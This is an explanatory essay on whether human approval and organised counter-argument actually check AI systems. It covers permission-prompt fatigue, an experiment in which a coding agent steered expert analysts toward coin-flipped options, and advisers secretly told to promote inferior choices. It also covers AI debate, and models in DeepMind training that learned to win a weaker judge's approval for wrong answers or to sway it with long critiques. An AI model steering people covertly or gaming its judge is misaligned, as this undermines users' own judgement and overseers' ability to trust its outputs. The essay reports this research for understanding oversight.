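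The company also offers evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged, all from customers who had agreed to this use of their data. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This evidence is weaker because users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and people may keep manual approval because their work is risky.

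The published percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they don't establish which mode causes less harm per session. As an invented example, suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, and ten in each did serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual-approval sessions and 417 auto-mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.4% for auto mode, even though both modes were equally safe.

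The controlled experiment is still good evidence that people catch few bad decisions when approval becomes routine clicking. If caseworkers at the benefits agency caught wrong cuts at the testers' overall rate, they would stop about 82 of the 600 a month, fewer than the 120 that claimants would have overturned on appeal. At the late-session rate, they would stop 30. Caseworkers who spend ten minutes on each file should do much better than people clicking through commands, but if the agency reduces that to one minute, they may perform more like the testers.

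### Experts and a coin flip

The dangerous commands had a right answer, but professionals often have to approve work in which several answers are defensible. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (2026) with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to establish what causes what.

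Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code on a question from a fictional farming cooperative. About 40% of the cooperative's members had joined its paid advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to roll the service out or discontinue it. The service would be worth extending if it raised productivity by around 3 to 4%. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices the analyst had to make to reach a recommendation, each with two options that a competent analyst could defend: whether to measure yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost, which of two statistical methods to use to compare farms, whether to cover the whole membership or only the farms that enrolled, and whether to count every farm equally or give larger producers more weight.

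For each analytical choice and the final recommendation, a secret coin flip determined which option the analyst's agent would favour. The researchers told the agent to make the best honest case for that option, without inventing or hiding anything, and to give way if the data clearly contradicted it. If the agent had no influence, analysts would have picked the favoured option about half the time. On the four analytical choices, they picked it 86% of the time.

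That figure includes agreement by chance. If the agent's preference determined a share *f* of the choices, and analysts matched the coin by chance in half of the rest, then *f* + (1 − *f*)/2 = 0.86, so *f* = 0.72. This matches the researchers' own estimate that the agent's preference shifted choices by 72 percentage points. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives a 95% confidence interval of 60 to 83 points for that estimate in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026). Agreement was highest on how to measure productivity (92%) and lowest on which farms to cover (81%).

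Most analysts had not stated a view before the agent gave its own. In the 38 cases where they had, they changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a detailed plan, then gave it to Claude Code and accepted both changes the agent proposed because of the coin flip.

The effect on the final recommendation was weaker. According to 新智元, 54% of analysts recommended extending the service when the agent favoured that, and 36% when it favoured the opposite. The estimated effect of 17 points was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.069), although with only about 25 analysts on each side, a real effect of that size would be easy to miss. By this stage, analysts had little room left for judgement. Each earlier choice could move the estimated benefit by several percentage points,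 and the board's threshold was only 3 or 4. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues could predict 82% of the rollout-or-discontinue recommendations from the coin flips on the four analytical choices alone, compared with 61% from always guessing the more common recommendation. An organisation that examines only the conclusion would therefore miss the earlier choices that shaped it.

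When the researchers later asked analysts to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Slightly more than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who always followed the agent were about as confident (71 out of 100 on average) as those who resisted at least once (73). Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

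Most of the analysts would have made the opposite choice, with equally good arguments, if the coin flip had gone the other way. Some of their behaviour was still reasonable. A person can sensibly accept a good argument and later repeat it, and someone asked why she chose a method will naturally give reasons rather than say who suggested them. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), an article on a German AI news site, reports that in 39% of the decisions the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely volunteered the case for the other option, and organised counter-argument is meant to fill that gap.

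### What the analyst study leaves open

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from looking at the data and then choosing the measure that gives the most striking result. The late registration is a reason for caution about borderline results, but it does little to weaken the 86% figure, because no reasonable choice of measure would turn a 50% agreement rate into 86%.

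KIberblick lists other limits that the researchers acknowledge. They had told the agent to take sides, and they used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but not the subject, and an agricultural economist might have had firmer views about how to measure a farm's productivity. Nearly a third of the analysts had at most two years of experience.

But removing the instruction wouldn't make the agent neutral. When it was assigned no preference in a check, it settled on the same five options in 91% of runs. In the experiment, the coin at least spread the agent's influence evenly between the options. If a thousand real teams use the same model, it may push them all the same way, and a manager who sees their reports agree could mistake that for independent confirmation.

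The agent also seems to have improved the work. In a comparison that 新智元 describes, graders who didn't know which analyses had involved AI found serious errors in 3 of the 50 done with it and 6 of the 11 done without it. If both groups had been equally prone to error, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a thousand comparisons. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without. But the 11 analysts who worked without AI had chosen to do so, and they may have differed from the rest in ways that also affected their accuracy.

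*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), a smaller study, provides contrary evidence. In it, 20 professionals thought aloud while using the same agent on a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Those with more expertise often accepted finishing less so that they could break the task into parts and check the agent's output. Whether an agent reduces serious errors therefore seems to depend on the task and on how the person uses it. Banning agents to protect independent judgement could easily make analyses worse, and judging agents only by the number of errors would miss their influence on choices where neither option is an error.

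### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole make a distinction that helps explain both experiments. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. A boss with the right to overrule a subordinate may still approve whatever the subordinate proposes, because she knows too little about the options to do better. In that case, the subordinate has real authority.

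In their model, the boss finds out which project is best for her with probability *E*, which she can raise by putting in more effort. The subordinate becomes informed with probability *e*. If the boss knows her best project, she picks it and gains *B*. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves the recommendation and gains *αB* on average, where *α* runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well their interests match. If neither knows anything, they do nothing. Before subtracting the cost of her effort, the boss can expect

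*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*.

A small increase in *E* therefore gains the boss (1 − *eα*)*B* per unit. If *e* and *α* are both 0.5, this is 0.75*B*. If both are 0.95, it is less than 0.1*B*. The more capable and trustworthy the subordinate is, the less the boss gains by checking, so it makes sense for her to check less.

A Claude Code user is in much the same position. Suppose one permission prompt in 500 is for a dangerous command, and each prompt takes 20 seconds to read properly. She would spend nearly three hours reading for every dangerous command, and most of that time would feel wasted. So users can stop reading carefully without being lazy or badly trained. As agents improve, dangerous actions should become rarer and the temptation to skim stronger, but the harm from one bad action may still far outweigh three hours of reading.

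The model fits the analysts less well. In the model, a boss who already knows which project she prefers overrules the subordinate, but analysts who had stated a preference gave it up in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed. Perhaps they held those preferences weakly, or found it tiring to argue with an agent that always had a reply. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), a proposal for organising research that people and AI systems do together, describes another source of influence, which is control over the hypotheses, evidence or alternatives that people see. Whoever has that control can shape a decision without having the right to approve it. The analysts could still have looked for the alternatives that the agent left out, since they had the data and unlimited freedom to ask questions, but they seldom used that freedom.

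Aghion and Tirole also assume that the boss knows *α*, but someone who uses an AI agent can't be sure how well its aims match hers. In September the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues that tested what happens when they don't match. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 participants rated their options in everyday decisions, such as choosing a fitness tracker or dealing with a fight with a friend, before and after consulting an AI adviser. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option, and these raised the odds that a participant preferred that option by roughly five to eight times. The analysts' agent argued for defensible options, whereas these advisers moved people away from a correct answer. Participants' impressions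 of the adviser gave them little warning. In the financial scenarios, 86.8% called one type of misaligned adviser helpful and 78.9% the other, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

### What earlier research found

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists described it long before there were AI agents. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Participants with the aid missed events when it failed to alert them, and they followed its wrong recommendations even when accurate instruments contradicted them. Participants who had only the instruments did better on the monitoring task.

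In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects both novices and experts, and that training or instructions can't prevent it. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without software that marks suspicious areas. The six most skilled readers detected fewer of the difficult cancers when they used the software.

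The same article describes an experiment on estate agents that didn't involve AI. Researchers changed the asking prices in property listings, and these influenced professional agents' valuations as much as undergraduates'. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it and talked about the property's features. The analysts did something similar with Claude Code's arguments, so the October result may partly reflect the known effect of anchoring, in which the first figure or opinion a person meets sways their judgment. The AI agent also supplies ready-made reasons, which make the borrowed opinion easier to defend and its origin harder to notice.

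Rarity also makes errors harder to catch. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) had people look for objects in cluttered images. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Someone approving an AI agent's commands is looking for bad ones, which may be even rarer, so some of the testers' failure probably had little to do with AI.

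### Policies that assume people can do it

Governments have nevertheless relied on human approval as a safeguard. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and policy researcher Ben Green surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some emphasize officials' discretion, and some require meaningful human involvement. Green compared them with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies require.

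Green's second criticism is that such policies can do harm. An agency that might have had to abandon a faulty algorithm can keep it by adding a human reviewer, who reassures the public without catching many errors. Green would instead require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review that justification before the agency adopts the system.

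The 2026 experiments support the first criticism more directly than the second. They show people failing to catch errors or to decide independently, but they don't show an organisation using people's approval to keep a bad system in use. In Anthropic's test, the automated alternative caught most of what the human reviewer missed, so removing human approval at every step could make a system safer. Green's approach would still require evidence from the setting in question, because a classifier for dangerous commands can't help a benefits agency determine whether a cleaner's employer paid her late.

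### Who takes the blame

If human reviewers catch so little, an organisation may still keep them because they can take the blame when the system fails. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people often blame the nearest human operator when a complex automated system fails, even if that operator had little control over it. She compares the operator to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. The operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

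A fatal crash shows how responsibility can fall on the person supervising an automated system. In March 2018, an Uber test car in automated mode killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if necessary, had been looking at her phone. US crash investigators named her inattention as the probable cause, but also found that Uber had supervised its drivers badly and done too little about automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. Prosecutors decided Uber bore no criminal liability. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

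She bore some of the blame, because a person who accepts a safety job should do it. Elish's argument is strongest where almost anyone would have failed. Of Anthropic's 1,053 testers, 910 approved the dangerous command. If one of them had done so at work and destroyed a database, a manager could have pointed to the tester's click in the log, even though the company had good reason to expect that mistake. Disciplining the tester would not make the next reviewer any more likely to catch a dangerous command.

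That doesn't prove that organisations appoint reviewers to have someone to blame, but Elish's argument doesn't depend on that intention. Even if a company adds an approval step in good faith, the signature will look like an independent judgement once something goes wrong. It seems fair to hold reviewers responsible only for errors that people in their position, with their workload, usually catch. If they would usually miss an error, the manager who set the workload and relied on the approval should answer for the result.

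### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU has written some of this research into law. Article 14 of the AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them during use. The high-risk list includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits, so it would cover the agency's software. General coding agents aren't on the list, so Article 14 doesn't require Claude Code to ask before each command unless someone builds it into a listed use.

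The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. For some systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for certain police and border uses. Under a separate article, organisations that use high-risk systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

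These duties require more than a human in the process. But most of them concern what the overseer *can* do, and Anthropic's testers could all have refused the command. Article 14 sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. It also relies partly on awareness of automation bias, although Parasuraman and Manzey found that instructions don't prevent it. Taking the word "effectively" seriously would require a developer to measure what overseers catch under a realistic workload, but a developer could instead supply a clear screen, a warning about bias and a stop button, and argue that it has complied.

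No court can settle that argument yet, because Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, such as benefits, credit and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions still give a European benefits agency a reason to involve a caseworker in its decisions. But until Article 14 applies, it doesn't oblige the software's supplier to design the system so that the caseworker could notice a late pay date.

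## What kinds of organised counter-argument improve a decision?

In 86% of cases, analysts who worked with Claude Code took the side that a coin flip had assigned to their agent, and they rarely heard the case for the other side. An organisation can make sure that somebody argues for it. People have tried to do this for centuries, first by giving a colleague the job of objecting and recently by giving it to a second AI model.

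### The appointed opponent

From 1587 the Catholic Church had an official, called the devil's advocate, who argued against each candidate for sainthood, for example by claiming that the reported miracles were fraudulent. In a company or agency, devil's advocacy usually means that one group drafts a plan, someone else attacks it, and the planners defend or revise it. In dialectical inquiry, the opponents must also draw up a rival plan. The management researcher Richard Cosier considered this the fundamental difference between the two methods, and thought that groups might get the same benefit without the rival plan.

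If the benefits agency wants to adopt a new version of its software, a devil's advocate might object that the supplier tested it on too few people whose wages are paid late. Under dialectical inquiry, she would also have to propose an alternative, such as keeping the old version and hiring seven caseworkers.

Laboratory groups do better with devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry than with neither. In 1986 David Schweiger and two colleagues compared both methods with ordinary consensus. Both led to better recommendations and assumptions, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and keener to keep working together. Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches*, repeated the comparison over time with fast-advancing middle managers, and both methods again did better than consensus. Valacich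 and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarise earlier research as showing that both methods also improve on taking an expert's advice unchallenged.

Researchers argued for years about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry is better, and Schwenk (1989) pooled the studies in *A meta‐analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry* to try to settle the question. Individual experiments have produced conflicting results. Schweiger's groups produced better assumptions with dialectical inquiry. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro studied 25 groups in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* and found that devil's advocacy led to better assumptions, though groups using it also took longer to finish their plans. An organisation probably loses little by choosing whichever method its staff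 will use.

These groups were solving assigned problems, and nobody's career depended on the plan. The evidence on disagreement among real executives is less clear. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), which combines data from 78 articles, describes four decades of research without consistent findings. The satisfaction result also matters in practice, because a team that dislikes the exercise will find reasons to skip it.

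### Why sincere dissent did better

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth doubted that an appointed opponent could replace a real one. She describes two experiments on this in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). In one, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and discussed by computer how much compensation an injured person should get. All the participants favoured a low sum. The messages they saw from their group were scripted. In some groups, every other member agreed with the participant. In the rest, one member argued for a high sum, either as her real opinion or because the experimenter had asked her to play devil's advocate. Her arguments were word for word the same in both cases.

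Participants who faced the sincere dissenter afterwards listed more thoughts of their own, on both sides of the case. Those who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of the position they already held, so the exercise had helped them convince themselves.

Nemeth's other experiment tested whether a better devil's advocate would fix this. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds and then proposed as many solutions as they could. In one condition, everyone knew that the devil's advocate believed what she was arguing. She differed from the sincere dissenter only in having been asked to play the part. She had no measurable effect on the number or quality of the solutions, and neither did the other devil's advocates. Only sincere dissent produced more solutions, and more creative ones.

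Nemeth's explanation is that people treat a role-player differently from a sincere dissenter. They know the role-player is acting, so they can't persuade her, and she risks nothing by objecting. A sincere dissenter takes a risk by speaking, which makes listeners wonder whether they have missed something. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth adds that a majority's power comes from its unanimity, so one challenger frees other people to think even if the challenger is wrong. Her explanation is plausible, but she worked it out after seeing the results.

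The two lines of research measured different things. Schweiger's groups produced better plans with a devil's advocate than with no opponent, while Nemeth counted thoughts and solutions and didn't establish who reached the right answer. So an appointed opponent may well be better than none but worse than a colleague who sincerely disagrees.

That is awkward for any organisation that wants to pay someone to object. If someone's job is to oppose every release, a director learns nothing from her opposition to the next one. The role would work better if she had to investigate the proposal and report what she really thinks, even if she thinks it is fine. The organisation can also look for dissenters it already has by asking everyone for a written view before the meeting and inviting those who disagree to speak. The Catholic Church did something like this after it abolished the traditional devil's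 advocate in 1983. When it considered Mother Teresa for sainthood, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, who had publicly called her a fraud, to argue against her. It heard his argument and decided that it was irrelevant.

An objector's sincerity matters less when other people can check the objection. If someone paid to argue against a decision produces a payslip proving that the cleaner earned her first April payment in March, nobody needs to know whether that person believes the objection. An organisation that creates such a post should therefore ask its holder for evidence and test results more than for speeches.

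### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Decision-makers can also supply the second opinion themselves by forming a view before they see the AI's. This is an example of what designers call a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept advice. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three such steps on 199 people: making them decide first, making them wait for the advice, and showing the advice only if they asked for it. People given these steps followed wrong advice less often than those who got the AI's answer with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy hard thinking benefited more than others.

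Training alone seems a weak substitute. *When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes a trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians took a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers, and then worked through six written cases. Half had access to accurate AI suggestions, and the other half to suggestions with errors planted in three of the cases. The physicians with flawed advice averaged 73.3% on a diagnostic reasoning score, against 84.9% for those with accurate advice. One patient had drooping eyelids, weakness that grew during the day and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease of the nerve–muscle connection. The AI suggested a different disease, ALS, and cited a test result that the physicians had never received. A physician who had already written down "myasthenia gravis" would at least have had to justify to herself why she was changing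 her diagnosis.

The result was less clear when Everett and colleagues tested a language model directly in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). They had 70 US clinicians diagnose written cases. Some saw the AI's opinion before giving their own, and others gave their own first. Both groups then got a summary of where the two opinions agreed and differed. Average accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% for clinicians who had only their usual resources. The difference between the two orders was small enough to be due to chance. This may be because the AI alone scored 90%, and there is little to gain from protecting people from advice that is usually right. Having reviewers write their own opinion first should help more when the advice is worse than their own judgement, or when several answers are defensible and the organisation wants its own people to choose.

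Even then, a reviewer can abandon what she wrote, as Anthropic's analysts often did when the agent disagreed with a view they had already stated. Analysts weren't randomly assigned to state a view, so this doesn't measure how much stating one helps. But writing down a view first takes little effort, and it leaves a record of who changed her mind and in which direction.

*AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (IT之家, 2026) reports that researchers suggest agents either ask for the user's view first or present the strongest arguments on both sides. The best evidence on the second approach comes from experiments on AI debate.

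### Two models and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a way to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Two equally matched models argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides which is right. The judge only has to recognise the better case, not work out the answer unaided. This assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

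Early tests of debate with human judges had mixed results. Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that one or two rounds of argument didn't help people answer hard questions about a text. Julian Michael and colleagues (2023) and Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had more success when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not. In Khan's study, human judges reached 88% accuracy with AI debaters, compared with 60% for people who had neither the text nor a debate. Most of the benefit disappeared when Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges that could see everything the debaters saw. Some of the earlier success had come from debaters quoting evidence that the judge lacked.

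More recent experiments have tested whether debate can correct people who start out wrong. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on disputed claims about COVID-19, with judges who held strong prior beliefs. After a debate, human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and AI judges that imitated people of different backgrounds were right 78.5% of the time.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on subjects that few of them knew, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each judge chose between two statements before and after reading an argument. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements in three turns of up to 100 words. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, one copy defended a single statement and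 answered the judge's questions. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

The improvement is statistically significant, but guessing could account for about half of it. The number of correct judges rose from 38 to 53 out of 92. If the debate had merely confused people into guessing, accuracy would still have risen from 41% to about 50%. The consultancy group started at 51%, so guessing would not have raised its score. Chance could also explain the difference between the two groups' final scores.

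Two other results in the study seem more useful for designing a review. Judges who were more confident after the debate were right more often, and those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time. An organisation could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to someone else. Accuracy also rose from 43.1% to 62.5% when Carro and colleagues combined the judges' separate votes. Letting judges talk to one another after the debate added nothing, which suggests reviewers should vote before they discuss.

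Weaker AI models were less reliable judges. With no beliefs planted beforehand, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be chance, and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such uneven results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their version, one model solves a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. They tried five pairs of models, using a score that gives equal weight to correct and incorrect solutions. Adding the critic raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in two.

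In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's objection as evidence instead of checking it. One of those judges verified solutions itself in 67–82% of the reviewed cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. A human manager who sees that "the critic has reviewed this" could easily start checking less too. Because there were only five pairs, this explanation is a good hypothesis rather than an established rule.

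The debates were also longer than necessary. A single critique worked as well as an exchange with rebuttals, and the judge reached the same verdict either way in 94–99% of cases. An organisation can therefore use one independent critique and someone to check it, which takes far less work than a staged debate.

### Does debate reward persuasion?

The obvious objection to debate is that the judge may reward the better talker. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, June 2026) strongly supports this objection. In four experiments with nearly 7,000 people, AI systems were more persuasive than laypeople, professional canvassers and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. In text conversations about British policy issues, the AI moved people's agreement 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than the elite debaters did. It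 also raised more than three times as much for charity as the canvassers did.

Worryingly, the number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People could hardly tell accurate claims from false ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated with whether the listener felt their partner had lied or made things up.

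But nobody argued back in these conversations. They resemble consultancy, or an agent recommending a plan to its user, much more than debate. In a debate, an equally skilled opponent has a reason to expose false claims. Khan and colleagues optimised debaters for persuasiveness and found that judges became more accurate. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) measured which side of a question each model favoured before the debate, and found that the models argued more persuasively for that side. This is another reason for hope when a model favours the true answer, but when it favours a false one, the debater defending the false answer has the advantage.

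Training can also teach a debater to exploit its judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, studied this at Google DeepMind using maths problems with known answers. A weaker model judged each solution eight times. If six votes accepted a solution, the model that wrote it received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. Without a critic, the writing model soon learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near the peak. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap between that and the peak without a critic.

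This worked only after the researchers limited critiques to at most 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every time because length swayed the judge. Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in people. Their AI normally wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly. When they made it write at about a human debater's length and at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it.

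A word limit therefore seems a simple and sensible rule for any AI system that argues before a judge. But some correct objections take more than 150 words to explain, and a dishonest debater can fit more false claims into 100 words than its opponent can refute in 100. Elasky and colleagues' result suggests that effort is better spent having the judge pick a few claims that would decide the matter and check them. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found debate the most promising of four methods for supervising stronger systems, but success still fell as the gap in ability between the system and its supervisor grew, which is a long-term concern.

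### Safety cases and defeaters

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. The nuclear, rail and offshore oil industries have used safety cases for decades. The proposer does part of the critic's work by breaking the main claim into smaller ones and attaching evidence to each, so that the critic can point to the exact step she rejects.

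A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, which may still be true. A good safety case lists the known defeaters and answers each one with new evidence, a change to the system or a narrower claim.

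Suppose the benefits agency wants to rely on version 2 of its software. All the figures are invented.

| Part of the case | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 2% of the benefit cuts that version 2 proposes will be wrong. |
| Evidence | Caseworkers checked 2,000 cuts it proposed for March to May and found 24 wrong (1.2%). |
| Defeater A | The caseworkers saw the software's reasons first, so automation bias may have hidden errors. |
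| Answer to A | A separate team works out the same 2,000 entitlements without seeing the software's output and finds 26 wrong cuts (1.3%). |
| Defeater B | Many employers pay December wages early, so workers get two pay packets in one month. The test included no December cases. |
| Answer to B | In 500 cuts proposed for last December, 45 are wrong (9%), and 41 of those involve two pay packets. The agency narrows the claim to cuts with one pay packet and sends the others to a caseworker. |

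Both defeaters are undercutting, because neither is evidence that the software makes too many mistakes. The agency can answer A without changing anything, because with 26 errors in 2,000 cuts, the true rate is unlikely to be above 1.9%. Investigating B produces a rebutting defeater, which shows that the original claim is false. At December's error rate, 6,000 cuts would include 540 wrong ones, nearly as many as under the old version. The narrower claim is still slightly uncertain. If 420 of the December cuts involved one pay packet and 4 of those were wrong, the rate is about 1%, but the sample is too small to rule out a true rate slightly above 2%. The agency should record that doubt and test more cases before the next December.

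Anthropic argued in a February risk report that there was a very low catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research and development. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument at Anthropic's invitation and with access to unpublished material. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) states: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The reviewers didn't have to argue that the risk was high to reach this judgement. For example, they thought Anthropic's survey of how people used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the small sample, the wording and framing of the questions, and METR's earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence for a different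 argument generally clear.

Safety cases have a long record in industry, but little experimental evidence supports them, and they can fail badly. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft that had a safety case caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed an aircraft with thirty years of service was safe anyway. A competent search for defeaters, meaning reasons the safety case might be wrong, could have found the fire hazard.

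Listing defeaters is meant to prevent this, but the people writing the list can only include those they think of, and they may prefer the ones they can answer. Nemeth's experiments suggest asking people who really doubt the claim to add to the list. Someone who can act on a serious defeater also has to read it, and whether that happens depends on who holds power over a release.

### Critics with the same blind spots

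An AI model can list defeaters in seconds, so organisations will be tempted to use AI both to write the safety case and to attack it, often with the same model in both roles. Elasky and colleagues used one model as both author and critic, as did Kenton and colleagues, and the critic still helped in many cases. Checking an answer can be easier than finding one. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, models that solved 60–74% of the problems correctly classified 76–91% of solutions as right or wrong.

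Code and logic problems give a critic something to check, such as an input that makes the program fail. But more critics may not help when the author and critic share a mistaken assumption. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (September 2026) examined cases in which one AI judge was confident and wrong. A panel of three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, gave the same wrong answer in 82 of 83 cases. If each of the three had been right 80% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of them would have been right in about 74. Some of the 83 may be mistakes in the answer key, which are more likely when every judge disagrees with it. Even so, the result shows that using a critic from a different company doesn't guarantee a different opinion.

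*SLMJury* (2026) found much the same with smaller models. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. No debate between models did better than its strongest member working alone.

Discussion among AI agents can make a decision worse by suppressing a correct minority opinion. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (Seck, 2026) cites a study of 3,600 medical cases in which this happened 24–38% of the time. Seck's own system has a separate step for challenging a decision. It got 10 of 11 insurance appeals right, compared with 6 and 5 for two simpler systems, but eleven cases are too few to tell whether the challenge step was responsible.

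Mixing models helped in Carro and colleagues' experiments. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in a correct minority switched to the wrong answer 25.8% of the time, while those in an incorrect minority switched to the right answer only 17.7% of the time. When the panel combined different models and personas, switches to the right answer were the more common kind. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, and slightly lowered that of identical ones.

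A critic from another model family is worth having, but the organisation should measure how often it catches the author's mistakes. The organisation may gain more by giving the critic different information. Even a much weaker model could catch the mistake in the cleaner's case if it had her March payslip.

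## Which AI actions should wait for human permission?

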